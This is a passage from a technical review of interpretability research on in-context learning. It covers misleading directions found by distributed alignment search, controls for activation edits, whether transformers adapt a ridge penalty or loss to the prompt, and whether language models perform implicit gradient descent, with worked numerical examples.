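An edit can have the intended effect on every new example and still mislead researchers about where the unedited network stores its targets or its estimate. The risk is greatest when they find the direction to edit by training it. In *distributed alignment search* (DAS), they keep the network's weights fixed and adjust a direction until patching along it produces the output they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along such a direction can produce that output even if the network doesn't normally use the direction.

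Their smallest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. It turns the input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is *dormant*, meaning it is 0 for every input.

Now take an activation from a run with input 5 and patch it into a run with input 1, but only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units equally:

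1. The two hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Along v they differ by 4/√2, and the whole of this difference comes from the disconnected first unit.
2. The patch adds that difference times v, which is (2, 2, 0). Because v mixes the two units, the dormant unit goes up by 2 as well.
3. The hidden vector is now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input were 5, even though the third unit, which encodes the input, still holds 1. The patch has used variation in a unit that has no effect to activate a unit that is otherwise constant. An experimenter who looked only at outputs would wrongly conclude that v encodes the input.

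Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to somebody, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". They used DAS to search one MLP layer, a part of the transformer that processes each position separately, for a direction encoding the order of the two names. Earlier work had found no significant role for this layer in the task. Patching along the direction DAS found still reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

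The layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything downstream. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they removed the part of a residual-stream direction that the relevant attention heads could not read, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, close to the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream at that position. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.) DAS could find a misleading direction even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the layer has learned.

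Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units, and they showed that a direction everyone accepts can also fail the check. In the three-unit network, the part of the third unit's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, while the shortened vector for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the correct direction does worse on the check than the misleading one. Rescaling both shortened vectors to length 1 doesn't help tell them apart, because both then give 5.

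Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP patch in GPT-2 changed which of the two names the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend the graded measure because several components may each contribute part of a signal. They concede that the layer could contain two directions that both carry the information and cancel each other out. The toy network also allows this reading, since patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4, offsetting the increase of 4 from v. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in GPT-2 because strong signals would have to cancel almost perfectly in many layers.

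Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explained the cancellation in general terms by proving that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz also traced much of the problem to the usual DAS loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, DAS with this loss found a direction in the last state before the output that moved the model's verdict on a movie review three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

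An edit that works through a dormant route is good enough for controlling the learner, provided that the learner still learns afterwards. But it isn't evidence of where the unedited network holds its targets, because the network doesn't use that route in normal runs.

### Controls for a claim about the objective

The simplest control is to repeat the edit with random directions of the same size. A large enough edit in almost any direction can disrupt a network, and some experiments use large ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention work that multiplied feature values by up to 15. If random edits change the predictions as much as the chosen one, the chosen direction has no special role. Yan and colleagues ran this control on their regression transformer by removing a few directions from its activations.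 The directions they had selected accounted for about 85% of what the network gained from its context on unfamiliar tasks, while the same number of random directions accounted for about 2%.

Beating a random direction is a weak test, though, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to everything the network uses. A vector from the wrong task is a harder comparison because it lies among the activations that the network does use. Each task's vector should make the network perform that task. If the vectors for tasks A and B both produce A, they probably carry something more general, such as a signal to start answering. Yan and colleagues kept the subspace of their task vectors but relabelled or rotated the vectors within it, and steering then failed. On a measure of distance from the intended predictions, where 0 is a perfect match, the altered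 vectors scored 0.14 to 0.20 and the correct ones 0.06.

The edited learner also has to remain competent, because damaging the network or freezing its answer would change its predictions too. If an edit replaced squared error with absolute error, the learner should still improve as examples arrive, perform well on absolute error, and be less affected by a single extreme target than before. The experimenter should therefore report its performance under both the old and the new loss at several context lengths. A claim of retargeting needs this control because retargeting means changing what a process optimizes while leaving its ability to optimize intact.

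A direction found by training must be tested on examples that were not used to find it. Wu and colleagues criticized an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only return the answer from the other run. In an in-context learner, it would overwrite the estimate and leave the objective unchanged. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest that the misleading effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The search must also be limited in the mappings it can use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS, becomes vacuous if researchers may use any mapping between activations and the variables of their hypothesis.

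To check for an unused route, researchers can first patch the whole state at the same place and compare the results. They can then remove whatever part of the direction cannot affect later layers, though the three-unit network shows that this second check isn't decisive by itself. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream, since no earlier result at the same position can bypass it, and tracing which components write to the direction and which read from it.

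It also helps to measure how far the edited activations lie from natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this for three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, and found that all of them produced activations outside the natural range. This is hard to avoid when an edit combines coordinates from different activations. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, taking one coordinate from (r, 0) and the other from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.4r from its centre. Such departures are harmless if they don't affect what later layers compute, but they can also activate hidden pathways or change behaviour only on inputs the experimenter didn't try. An edit that seems to change only the target in ten contexts may therefore do something else in an eleventh, so the new examples should include inputs and targets unlike those used to find the edit.

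## Does an in-context learner choose its loss from the context?

The construction for gradient descent keeps its squared-error rule in the weights, so editing the activations cannot replace it. If a learner instead inferred part of its loss from the examples, that part would vary from prompt to prompt. It would therefore have to pass through the activations, where an experimenter could in principle overwrite it.

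The most plausible candidate is the penalty in ridge regression. For the earlier targets of 1, 1 and 7, with every input equal to 1, the ridge answer is

w = 9 / (3 + λ),

and the best λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the learner infers a noise variance of 1.5. Then λ is 1.5 and the answer is 2. Doubling the assumed noise level (the standard deviation) quadruples the variance, so λ becomes 6 and the answer becomes 1. Someone who could set an internal noise estimate would therefore change the loss without touching the data.

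Subtracting 1.5 from every target also moves the answer from 2 to 1, but the two edits give different answers on new examples. For the targets −1, −1 and −7, the larger penalty gives −1 and the shifted targets give −3. On the original examples, the penalty edit can move the answer anywhere between 0 and the least-squares answer of 3, but no higher, and the learner still squares its errors.

### Two ways to select an algorithm

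*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer can select its learning algorithm from the context. Its attention layers replace softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0. One layer can then take an approximate gradient step on many convex losses, because each head computes one piece of the loss's derivative and the layer sums the pieces. Ridge regression needs at most three heads per layer. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, the number of heads grows with the square of the required accuracy.

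The same theorem covers the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. If the loss becomes linear at a residual of 1, the Huber estimate for the values 1, 1 and 7 is 1.5, while the least-squares estimate is 3. So a transformer can use a loss that resists outliers, but each of these losses is still built into the weights. The network needs an extra mechanism to choose between losses, and Bai and colleagues constructed two.

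In *validation after fitting*, the transformer splits the examples into a training part and a validation part, which are marked with different codes in the input. It fits K ridge regressions to the training part, each with its own fixed penalty, and measures their squared error on the validation part. Three more layers then output the prediction of the regression with the lowest validation error, or a blend of predictions from regressions whose error is close to the lowest. When the data are noisy, this tends to select a large penalty, because a lightly penalized regression fits the noise in the training part and has a higher validation error.

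Choosing a penalty by validation needs plenty of data, because with few examples the choice can depend on which one is held out. Suppose the targets are 1, 1 and 7, and the candidate penalties are 1.5 and 6. If the network fits 1 and 7 and validates on the other 1, the two predictions are 8/3.5 ≈ 2.29 and 8/8 = 1, so the larger penalty gives the lower validation error. If it fits the two 1s and validates on the 7, the predictions are 0.57 and 0.25, so the smaller penalty does. In the theorem, the gap to the best possible error is at most of order (log K / N)^(1/3) for N examples, which shrinks slowly as N grows.

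This mechanism is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer than a gradient step is, since the network compares candidates by an explicit score. The scores depend on the prompt, so they must be in the activations. An experimenter who lowered the score for λ = 6 would make the network output that candidate's answer, and the same penalty would apply to later examples if the edit stayed in place. But the network completes all K fits before comparing them, so the edit would select one of the finished estimates, and the K penalties and the validation loss would remain in the weights.

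In *testing before fitting*, a transformer computes a statistic of the examples and uses it to choose an algorithm. Bai and colleagues give the example of checking for binary labels. The transformer gives each label a score of 1 if it is exactly 0 or 1 and a score of 0 if it is clearly neither, then averages the scores. A single attention layer with six heads can do this. If all the labels are binary, the transformer approximates logistic regression. If they come from a continuous distribution that isn't concentrated around 0 and 1, it approximates least squares with high probability.

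Here one number controls the form of the loss, not just the strength of its penalty. Setting that number to 1 on a regression prompt should make the network fit a logistic model to labels that aren't binary. The Alignment Forum discussion imagined a similar circuit, which a prompt could switch between gradient descent on different losses. Bai and colleagues also constructed a test for linear correlation, which would let a network predict only when the signal is strong relative to the noise. Their construction for matching a ridge penalty to the noise instead uses validation after fitting.

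### What trained networks did

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. Bai and colleagues also proved that training on enough sequences leads to nearly the best possible error on mixed noise levels, if training finds the weights with the lowest training loss. This guarantee applies to the error and does not establish which mechanism the network would use.

In the experiments, a GPT-2-style transformer was trained on 20-dimensional regression prompts with a noise level of either 0.1 or 0.5. The best ridge penalties for these levels are 0.2 and 5. The trained network came close to the best possible error on both levels, and after 20 examples it did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Networks trained on only one noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. So the same architecture can learn either a fixed penalty or one that adapts to the prompt, depending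 on whether the noise varied during training. Another network, trained on a mixture of regression and classification, matched least squares on regression and logistic regression on classification.

All of this evidence is behavioural. The exact Bayesian prediction for mixed noise is an average of ridge answers, with weights that depend on the data, and a network could approximate it without validating anything. Averaging also makes the loss harder to identify. In the one-number example, the equally weighted average of the answers 2 and 1 is 1.5, which a penalty of 3 would also give. With several inputs, generally no single penalty reproduces the average, so the learner might have no ridge loss to edit.

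*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similar match on mixtures of task families, also based on error curves. The transformer's error followed that of the Bayesian mixture and, with enough examples, approached the error of a predictor given the correct family. More noise made the family harder to identify.

There is slightly more internal evidence that transformers use the context to choose which elements belong together, which is closer to choosing targets than to choosing a loss. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies sequences in which each element depends on an earlier one at an unknown distance. It constructs a three-layer transformer that scores the possible distances and copies the element at the highest-scoring distance. The construction's attention patterns resemble those of trained transformers.

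### Linear transformers trained on varying noise

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of how a network handles noise internally, in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*. They trained linear transformers with one to seven layers on prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions. The noise level was constant within each prompt but varied between prompts. In one set of experiments, it was drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum. They compared a version with full weight matrices, one with diagonal matrices, and a more restricted one called GD++, whose attention scores depend on the inputs but not the labels.

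Their baselines were closed-form ridge regressions. The constant baseline used one noise estimate for all prompts. The adaptive baseline estimated the noise in each prompt from the residuals of a least-squares fit, and the tuned baseline added a cap and a correction factor to that estimate. With a maximum noise level of 5, the networks' errors, minus the error of a ridge regression that knew the true noise, were:

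| Layers | Full | Diagonal | GD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.118 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.059 | 0.344 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.344 |
| 7 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.344 |

The constant baseline had an error of 0.365, the adaptive one 0.068 and the tuned one 0.049. With two or more layers, GD++ stayed near the constant baseline, although it trained on the same varied prompts. The other two versions needed four layers to beat the adaptive baseline. With a maximum noise level of 3, the tuned baseline still had a slightly lower error than the seven-layer networks. No single penalty could produce errors as low as those of the other two versions, so the context does affect how strongly they shrink their answers.

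The failure of GD++ indicates where the information about noise enters. In the other versions, the attention score between two examples can include the product of their labels. Added up over the context, these products let a layer multiply every label, along with the provisional prediction, by

1 + cS, with S = Σᵢ yᵢ²,

where c is a constant in the weights. If c is negative, larger labels lead to more shrinkage. For 1, 1 and 7, S is 51, and c = −1/153 would shrink the least-squares answer of 3 to 2. For 3, 3 and 3, which have the same average but no scatter, S is 27 and the answer would be 2.47.

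However, S also grows with the size of the signal. For the labels 5, 5 and 5, S is 75, so the same layer would cut the answer from 5 to 2.55 even though the data contain no noise. Later layers can do better because earlier ones subtract part of the fit from the labels. For example, subtracting 3 from the labels 1, 1 and 7 leaves −2, −2 and 4. The sum of their squares, 24, reflects only the scatter. This may be why two-layer networks behaved much as if there were only one noise level, while deeper ones did not.

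Vladymyrov and colleagues describe another mechanism, in which one layer changes the inputs and the next takes a gradient step whose size depends on the noise. Smaller steps on noisy data have much the same effect as a larger penalty. By assuming that a further term is small, they derive a step proportional to 1 + c′Σrᵢ², where rᵢ are the least-squares residuals and c′ is another constant. Without that assumption, the step is proportional to 1 + c′S, so its size again depends on the signal as well as the noise, unless earlier layers have removed the signal.

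None of this amounts to estimating the noise and then solving a ridge regression. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that two layers can match ridge regression exactly at two noise levels as the number of examples grows. In their scaling, ridge regression multiplies the answer by 1/(1 + σ²), but the network can only use a factor that decreases linearly with σ². For noise variances of 1 and 9, the correct factors are 0.5 and 0.1, and the line 0.55 − 0.05σ² passes through both. At a variance of 4 the line gives 0.35 instead of 0.2, and at 16 it gives a negative number. Similarly, a trained network with full matrices had the lowest error on the two noise levels in its training data but did worse than the diagonal version on levels it had not seen.

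The noise estimate is hard to edit because no activation holds it by itself. The layer writes only the product of S and each label into the residual stream. The leftover labels also carry the noise information, but later layers fit those same values, so changing them to change the noise estimate also changes the targets. For example, doubling leftover labels of −2, −2 and 4 would quadruple their sum of squares. The least-squares answer would stay at 3 because the leftovers add up to zero, but the effect would be the same as giving the network the targets −1, −1 and 11.

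### Noisy labels, outliers and attacks

Most experiments in which in-context learners tolerate bad data have a simpler explanation than the learner adapting its loss. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional regression with six kinds of label noise. Performance stayed close to the noise-free case up to a noise level of about 0.45 for normally distributed noise, but only 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise, which adds a positive or negative spike to some labels and leaves the rest unchanged. With salt-and-pepper noise, the transformers did worse than the simple baselines.

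A learner that detected the spikes and switched to absolute error should do well on such data, because minimizing absolute error can ignore rare spikes completely. The result is therefore evidence against such a switch, though if the training labels were clean, nothing in training would have taught the networks to make one.

Cheng and colleagues then trained separate networks on labels with different amounts of normally distributed noise. Networks trained on more noise did much better when the test noise was above 0.5. Since each network was trained at only one noise level, training could have given each its own fixed penalty. The larger networks also remained accurate on clean prompts, but they could have done so without turning the penalty off, because with 100 examples a penalty of 1 shrinks the answer by only about 1%.

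A fixed penalty can cause errors when the prompt length changes. *In-Context Learning with Representations* (2024) analyses a transformer that learns ridge regression with an assumed noise level. This level is m/N times the best value, where N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is a constant of the set-up. The network therefore underfits with fewer than m examples and overfits with more.

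Outliers offer a clearer case of the context affecting the fit. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) analyses Mamba, a gated alternative to the transformer. After training on prompts in which some inputs contain outliers, the gates suppress the corrupted examples and give more weight to those close to the query. In regression, this would amount to giving each example its own weight in the loss. Those weights depend on the prompt, so an experimenter could look for them in the activations, but training fixes the rule that assigns them. If a gate removed the 7 from 1, 1 and 7, ordinary least squares would give 1, the same answer as minimising absolute error on all three values.

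Without such a gate, squared error does not limit the influence of one example. With a penalty of 1.5, replacing the 7 with 448 raises the answer from 2 to 100, while an absolute-error learner stays at 1. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) found this kind of vulnerability in practice. According to the summary in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), altering the context can make a transformer output an arbitrary value for an unaltered query.

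Kumano's own analysis concerns attacks on the query, with clean examples. The task is to separate two normally distributed classes whose orientation changes from prompt to prompt. During training, an adversary shifts each query by up to a fixed distance. Kumano proved that with enough layers, training tasks and examples, the network approaches the best possible classifier under attack. If the features are independent, that classifier gives feature i the weight

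μᵢ / (vᵢ + τ),

where μᵢ is its mean, vᵢ its variance and τ a penalty that grows with the size of the attack. For two features with a mean of 1 and variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 1 and 0.25 without a penalty, and 0.2 and 0.125 with τ = 4.

The penalty in this case comes from training. The network infers the orientation of the classes from the examples, but τ depends on an attack size that is the same for every prompt. The context could not supply this size, because clean examples contain no information about how far an adversary will shift the query. In an experiment with six-layer softmax transformers on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.4% to 67.0%.

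### Has anyone set the noise estimate?

A limited literature search found no experiment in which researchers located an internal noise estimate in a trained network and changed its value, though one may exist. Bai and colleagues tested only the input-output behaviour of their trained networks, and Vladymyrov and colleagues analysed weights and predictions but did not edit activations.

A probe alone would not be enough to find such a variable, because the probe could compute the noise itself even if the network's penalty were fixed. Patching is more promising than it was for a loss fixed in the weights, because a noisy prompt and a clean one can have different penalties. The prompts 1, 1, 7 and 3, 3, 3 are a useful pair because both have a least-squares answer of 3 and differ only in their scatter. If a patch from the noisy prompt carried only the noise estimate, the answers to 3, 3, 3 and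 −3, −3, −3 would both shrink towards 0 by the same proportion. If it carried the noisy prompt's answer, it would pull both towards that same number.

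## Do pretrained language models contain such an optimizer?

The regression transformers were trained on prompts made of examples, so they could be expected to learn to use examples. Language models get most of their training, called *pretraining*, from predicting the next word of ordinary text. They learn to pick up a task from a prompt even though this training doesn't target that ability. A language model's in-context loss or targets can be edited only if pretraining also produces an inner learner that has them.

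### Does a language model fine-tune itself?

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that GPT models learn from examples in a prompt by implicit *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning normally means training an existing network further on a particular task, which changes its weights. In their account, attending to the examples has the same effect as changing the weights, although the weights stay fixed.

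The argument uses the same match between gradient descent and linear attention as von Oswald and colleagues' construction. Dai and colleagues write the output of a linear attention head with query q as

A₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q),

where A₀q comes from the text of the question itself and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. Because the sum has the form of a gradient update, they call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" and treat the sum as a change to A₀.

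In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the sum is a gradient step on squared error only because the weights make every value a residual. Dai and colleagues do not show that the values in a GPT model are errors of any kind. Their rearrangement works for every linear attention head, even one with random weights, so it cannot identify a loss. It also omits the softmax, and they acknowledge that standard attention may be more complicated.

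The case therefore depends on their experiments, which used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification tasks. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples. Fine-tuning took one step per example, in prompt order, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. It used the usual next-word loss, so on this account the in-context loss would have the same form as the training objective.

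| Measure of similarity | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompted model also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention weights within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

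These are averages over the six tasks. A cosine of 1 means two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.2, only 4% of one change's squared length lies along the other.

The percentages in the first row are high partly because prompting worked better than fine-tuning. On SST2, a task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. With those examples, it got 91.8% of fine-tuning's corrections right, no more than its overall accuracy would suggest. The overlap is more informative on SST5, a version with five labels, where the prompted model got 66.7% of the corrections right and 45.0% of all sentences.

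Random changes are a weak baseline for the cosine similarities. Fine-tuning and prompting both make the model better at the same task, so their effects could resemble each other more than they resemble noise even if the mechanisms had nothing in common. Dai and colleagues also list properties that the two share, such as using the same examples in the same order and affecting only keys and values, but they designed the fine-tuning to have them.

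They also adapted momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, by adding a running average of past values to attention. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the running average favours recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, so the improvement doesn't require attention to be gradient descent.

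### Similar scores in untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that one of the measures could create similarity by itself. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose that this original output, z, has length 1, and that prompting adds a random vector r while fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′. Let r and r′ have a squared length of 3 and be perpendicular to z and to each other. Then z + r and z + r′ both have length 2. Scaling them to length 1 and subtracting z leaves

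(r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2.

Both contain −z, so their cosine is 1/4, which is higher than either average in the original study. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity over the six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102. They also compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention weights, instead of comparing the weights themselves.

They then applied both procedures to a network with random weights, which has not acquired the ability to learn from a prompt:

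| Task | Change in attention output: trained | Untrained | Change in attention weights: trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the trained network averages 0.086 and the untrained one 0.088, so this score is not evidence of a learned optimizer. The result for attention weights is less clear, because the trained network scored higher on three of the five tasks and much higher on SST5. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models achieve comparable scores describes the results for outputs better than those for weights.

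Ordinary fine-tuning is also an implausible model of a forward pass because it computes the gradient for a layer by sending the error backwards from the output through all later layers, whereas in a forward pass a layer receives information only from earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next word and learns from its own error. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. These scores are still low, and the researchers couldn't rule out side effects such as the variant's larger updates.

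Deutch and colleagues stress that the studies of small transformers make a different claim from Dai and colleagues. In those studies, the inner learner adjusts a small function, such as a linear rule, that the network represents internally. In Dai and colleagues' version, the language model adjusts itself. Evidence against this version therefore doesn't settle whether a language model contains a small inner learner.

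### Example order and output probabilities

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for differences in behaviour between in-context learning and gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. To test whether order matters in a prompt, they gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a news-classification task, in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more with the order than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples. The other models they tested, Qwen-7B and GPT-J, showed the same pattern.

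This counts against any algorithm that ignores order, but gradient descent on one example at a time depends on order. If every input is 1, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.5, the targets 1 and then 7 move the weight to 0.5 and then 3.75. In the reverse order, the weight moves to 3.5 and then 2.25. Deutch and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues updated sequentially in this way. A stack of gradient-descent attention layers can also depend on order, because each position attends only to the examples before it.

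Shen and colleagues partly addressed this by including two optimizers that update on small batches, and the prompted model was more sensitive to example order than either. But they trained with these optimizers for 200 passes over the examples and measured sensitivity every 20 passes, and the optimizers' sensitivity declined as training went on. Dai and colleagues' procedure makes only one pass, and order should matter more at that stage.

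In another experiment, Shen and colleagues compared a model's ten most likely next tokens after prompting with one, two, four or eight examples and after fine-tuning on the same examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested an inner learner might be. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders shared more of these tokens than a prompted and a fine-tuned model did. The gap changed little between models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On AGNews, fine-tuning on eight examples gave only 42% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 512 raised it to 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer examples.

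However, when the researchers compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths, most pairs also shared few of their top tokens. Two versions of gradient descent can therefore differ as much as prompting and fine-tuning do, so low overlap rules out only the versions they tried. They could not test every subset of weights that might contain an inner learner, because there are far too many.

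They also compared LLaMA's weights with the hand-built constructions. At LLaMA's size, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer values near zero. This is weak evidence, because the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

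### A weight change that always exists

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an exact equivalence between examples in a prompt and a change of weights, and it holds with softmax attention. It concerns the feed-forward layer, or MLP, that follows attention in each transformer block. Let W be the first weight matrix of this layer. Let a be the vector that attention passes to it when the prompt contains only the question, and a′ the vector when the examples are there too. The aim is to find a change ΔW that has the same effect as the examples:

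(W + ΔW)a = Wa′.

If a is not zero, one solution is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying this by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels. Adding Wa then gives Wa′, as required.

ΔW is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It doesn't change the layer's response to inputs perpendicular to a, and no other solution has a smaller sum of squared entries. In a standard transformer, the residual stream also carries the attention output around the feed-forward layer, so the equivalence requires adding a′ − a to a bias as well. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

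With single numbers, the identity is almost trivial. If W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 3, the layer with the examples computes 2 × 3 = 6. The formula gives ΔW = 4, so the changed layer also computes (2 + 4) × 1 = 6.

Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. Any sequence of weight changes can be written this way. For example, to move a weight from 2 to 6 with a step size of 1, choose the loss L(W) = −4W. Its gradient is −4 everywhere, so one step adds 4. This loss has no minimum, a different one applies at each token, and you can write it down only after you know the change it is supposed to explain. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form follows from algebra alone and that it holds for any prompt and any weights, even before training.

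This equivalence is too general to identify an objective, because a network that always repeated the last label in the prompt would satisfy it as well as one that fitted a regression. The equivalence also yields no predictions for the new-example test, because computing the new ΔW requires running attention on the new example, which already produces the answer. ΔW depends on the question too, so the examples do not correspond to a single fitted rule.

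Two further results in the paper concern a real objective. In the first, Dherin and colleagues choose weights for a linear attention layer so that the implicit change becomes one gradient step on squared error. The objective comes from the chosen weights, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In the second, they compare implicit changes with fine-tuning and find that both reduce the error in similar ways and move the weights in similar directions. But the "pretrained transformer" in that experiment was trained on linear regression, so the comparison doesn't show what a language model does.

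### Turning prompts into weight edits

Because the exact ΔW differs from token to token, it cannot simply replace a prompt. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for one edit that works for many inputs. They ran a model with and without an instruction, recorded the difference δᵢ that the instruction made to each attention output aᵢ, and chose the matrix M that minimizes

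Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖².

The average of the δᵢ gave a correction to the bias. These edits were applied layer by layer to Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. Without the instruction, the edited model added and multiplied lists of numbers with 100% accuracy, the same as the original model with the instruction, and ten examples were enough to compute the edit. For translation from French, accuracy was 92.7% with the edit and 97.4% with the instruction. For naming a country's capital, it was 47.6% with the edit and 79.0% with the instruction.

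The researchers use the squared error to compute the edit, so it isn't evidence for or against a loss inside Gemma. In the terms used for in-context learners, the edit most resembles overwriting the estimate, because it stores the effect of having read the instruction. The same algebra turns an instruction to translate into a weight change, even though the instruction contains no examples to fit.

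Mazzawi and colleagues also stored new lists of paired items in the weights. Accuracy was 100% for lists of up to four pairs and 91% for 32 pairs, but it dropped sharply when the question was worded differently from the one used to compute the edit. A claim to have retargeted a learner would require evidence that the edited model still learns normally from new examples, which these accuracy figures do not provide.

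### Numerical regression in a language model

Giving a language model numbers instead of sentences makes it easier to compare with known learning algorithms. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an informal blog post, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt contained examples of a non-linear function of four variables, written as text, and the model had to predict the next output. The post compares the model's answers on 100 prompts of 25 examples with those of about two dozen standard methods and simple baselines. On roughly half the prompts, the model's squared error was 20–30% lower than that of the best standard method. On the rest, the post describes the model's performance as close to that of nearest-neighbour methods in one passage and as clearly worse than that of the traditional methods in another.

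If these results hold up, the model does more than repeat or average the outputs in its prompt. The post also suggests that good non-linear regression must involve internal optimization because such problems have no closed-form solution, but this doesn't follow, since two of the post's own comparison methods need no iterative search. Nearest-neighbour regression averages the outputs of the most similar examples, and kernel ridge regression has a closed form. Attention is well suited to something like nearest neighbours, since it can give more weight to examples that resemble the question.

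The post also tracks, layer by layer, how the model's output favours one method's prediction over another's. These preferences shift sharply around layers 27 to 31, mostly because of the feed-forward layers. This suggests where the model forms its answer, but it doesn't identify a loss or a procedure for lowering one.

### How secure is the premise?

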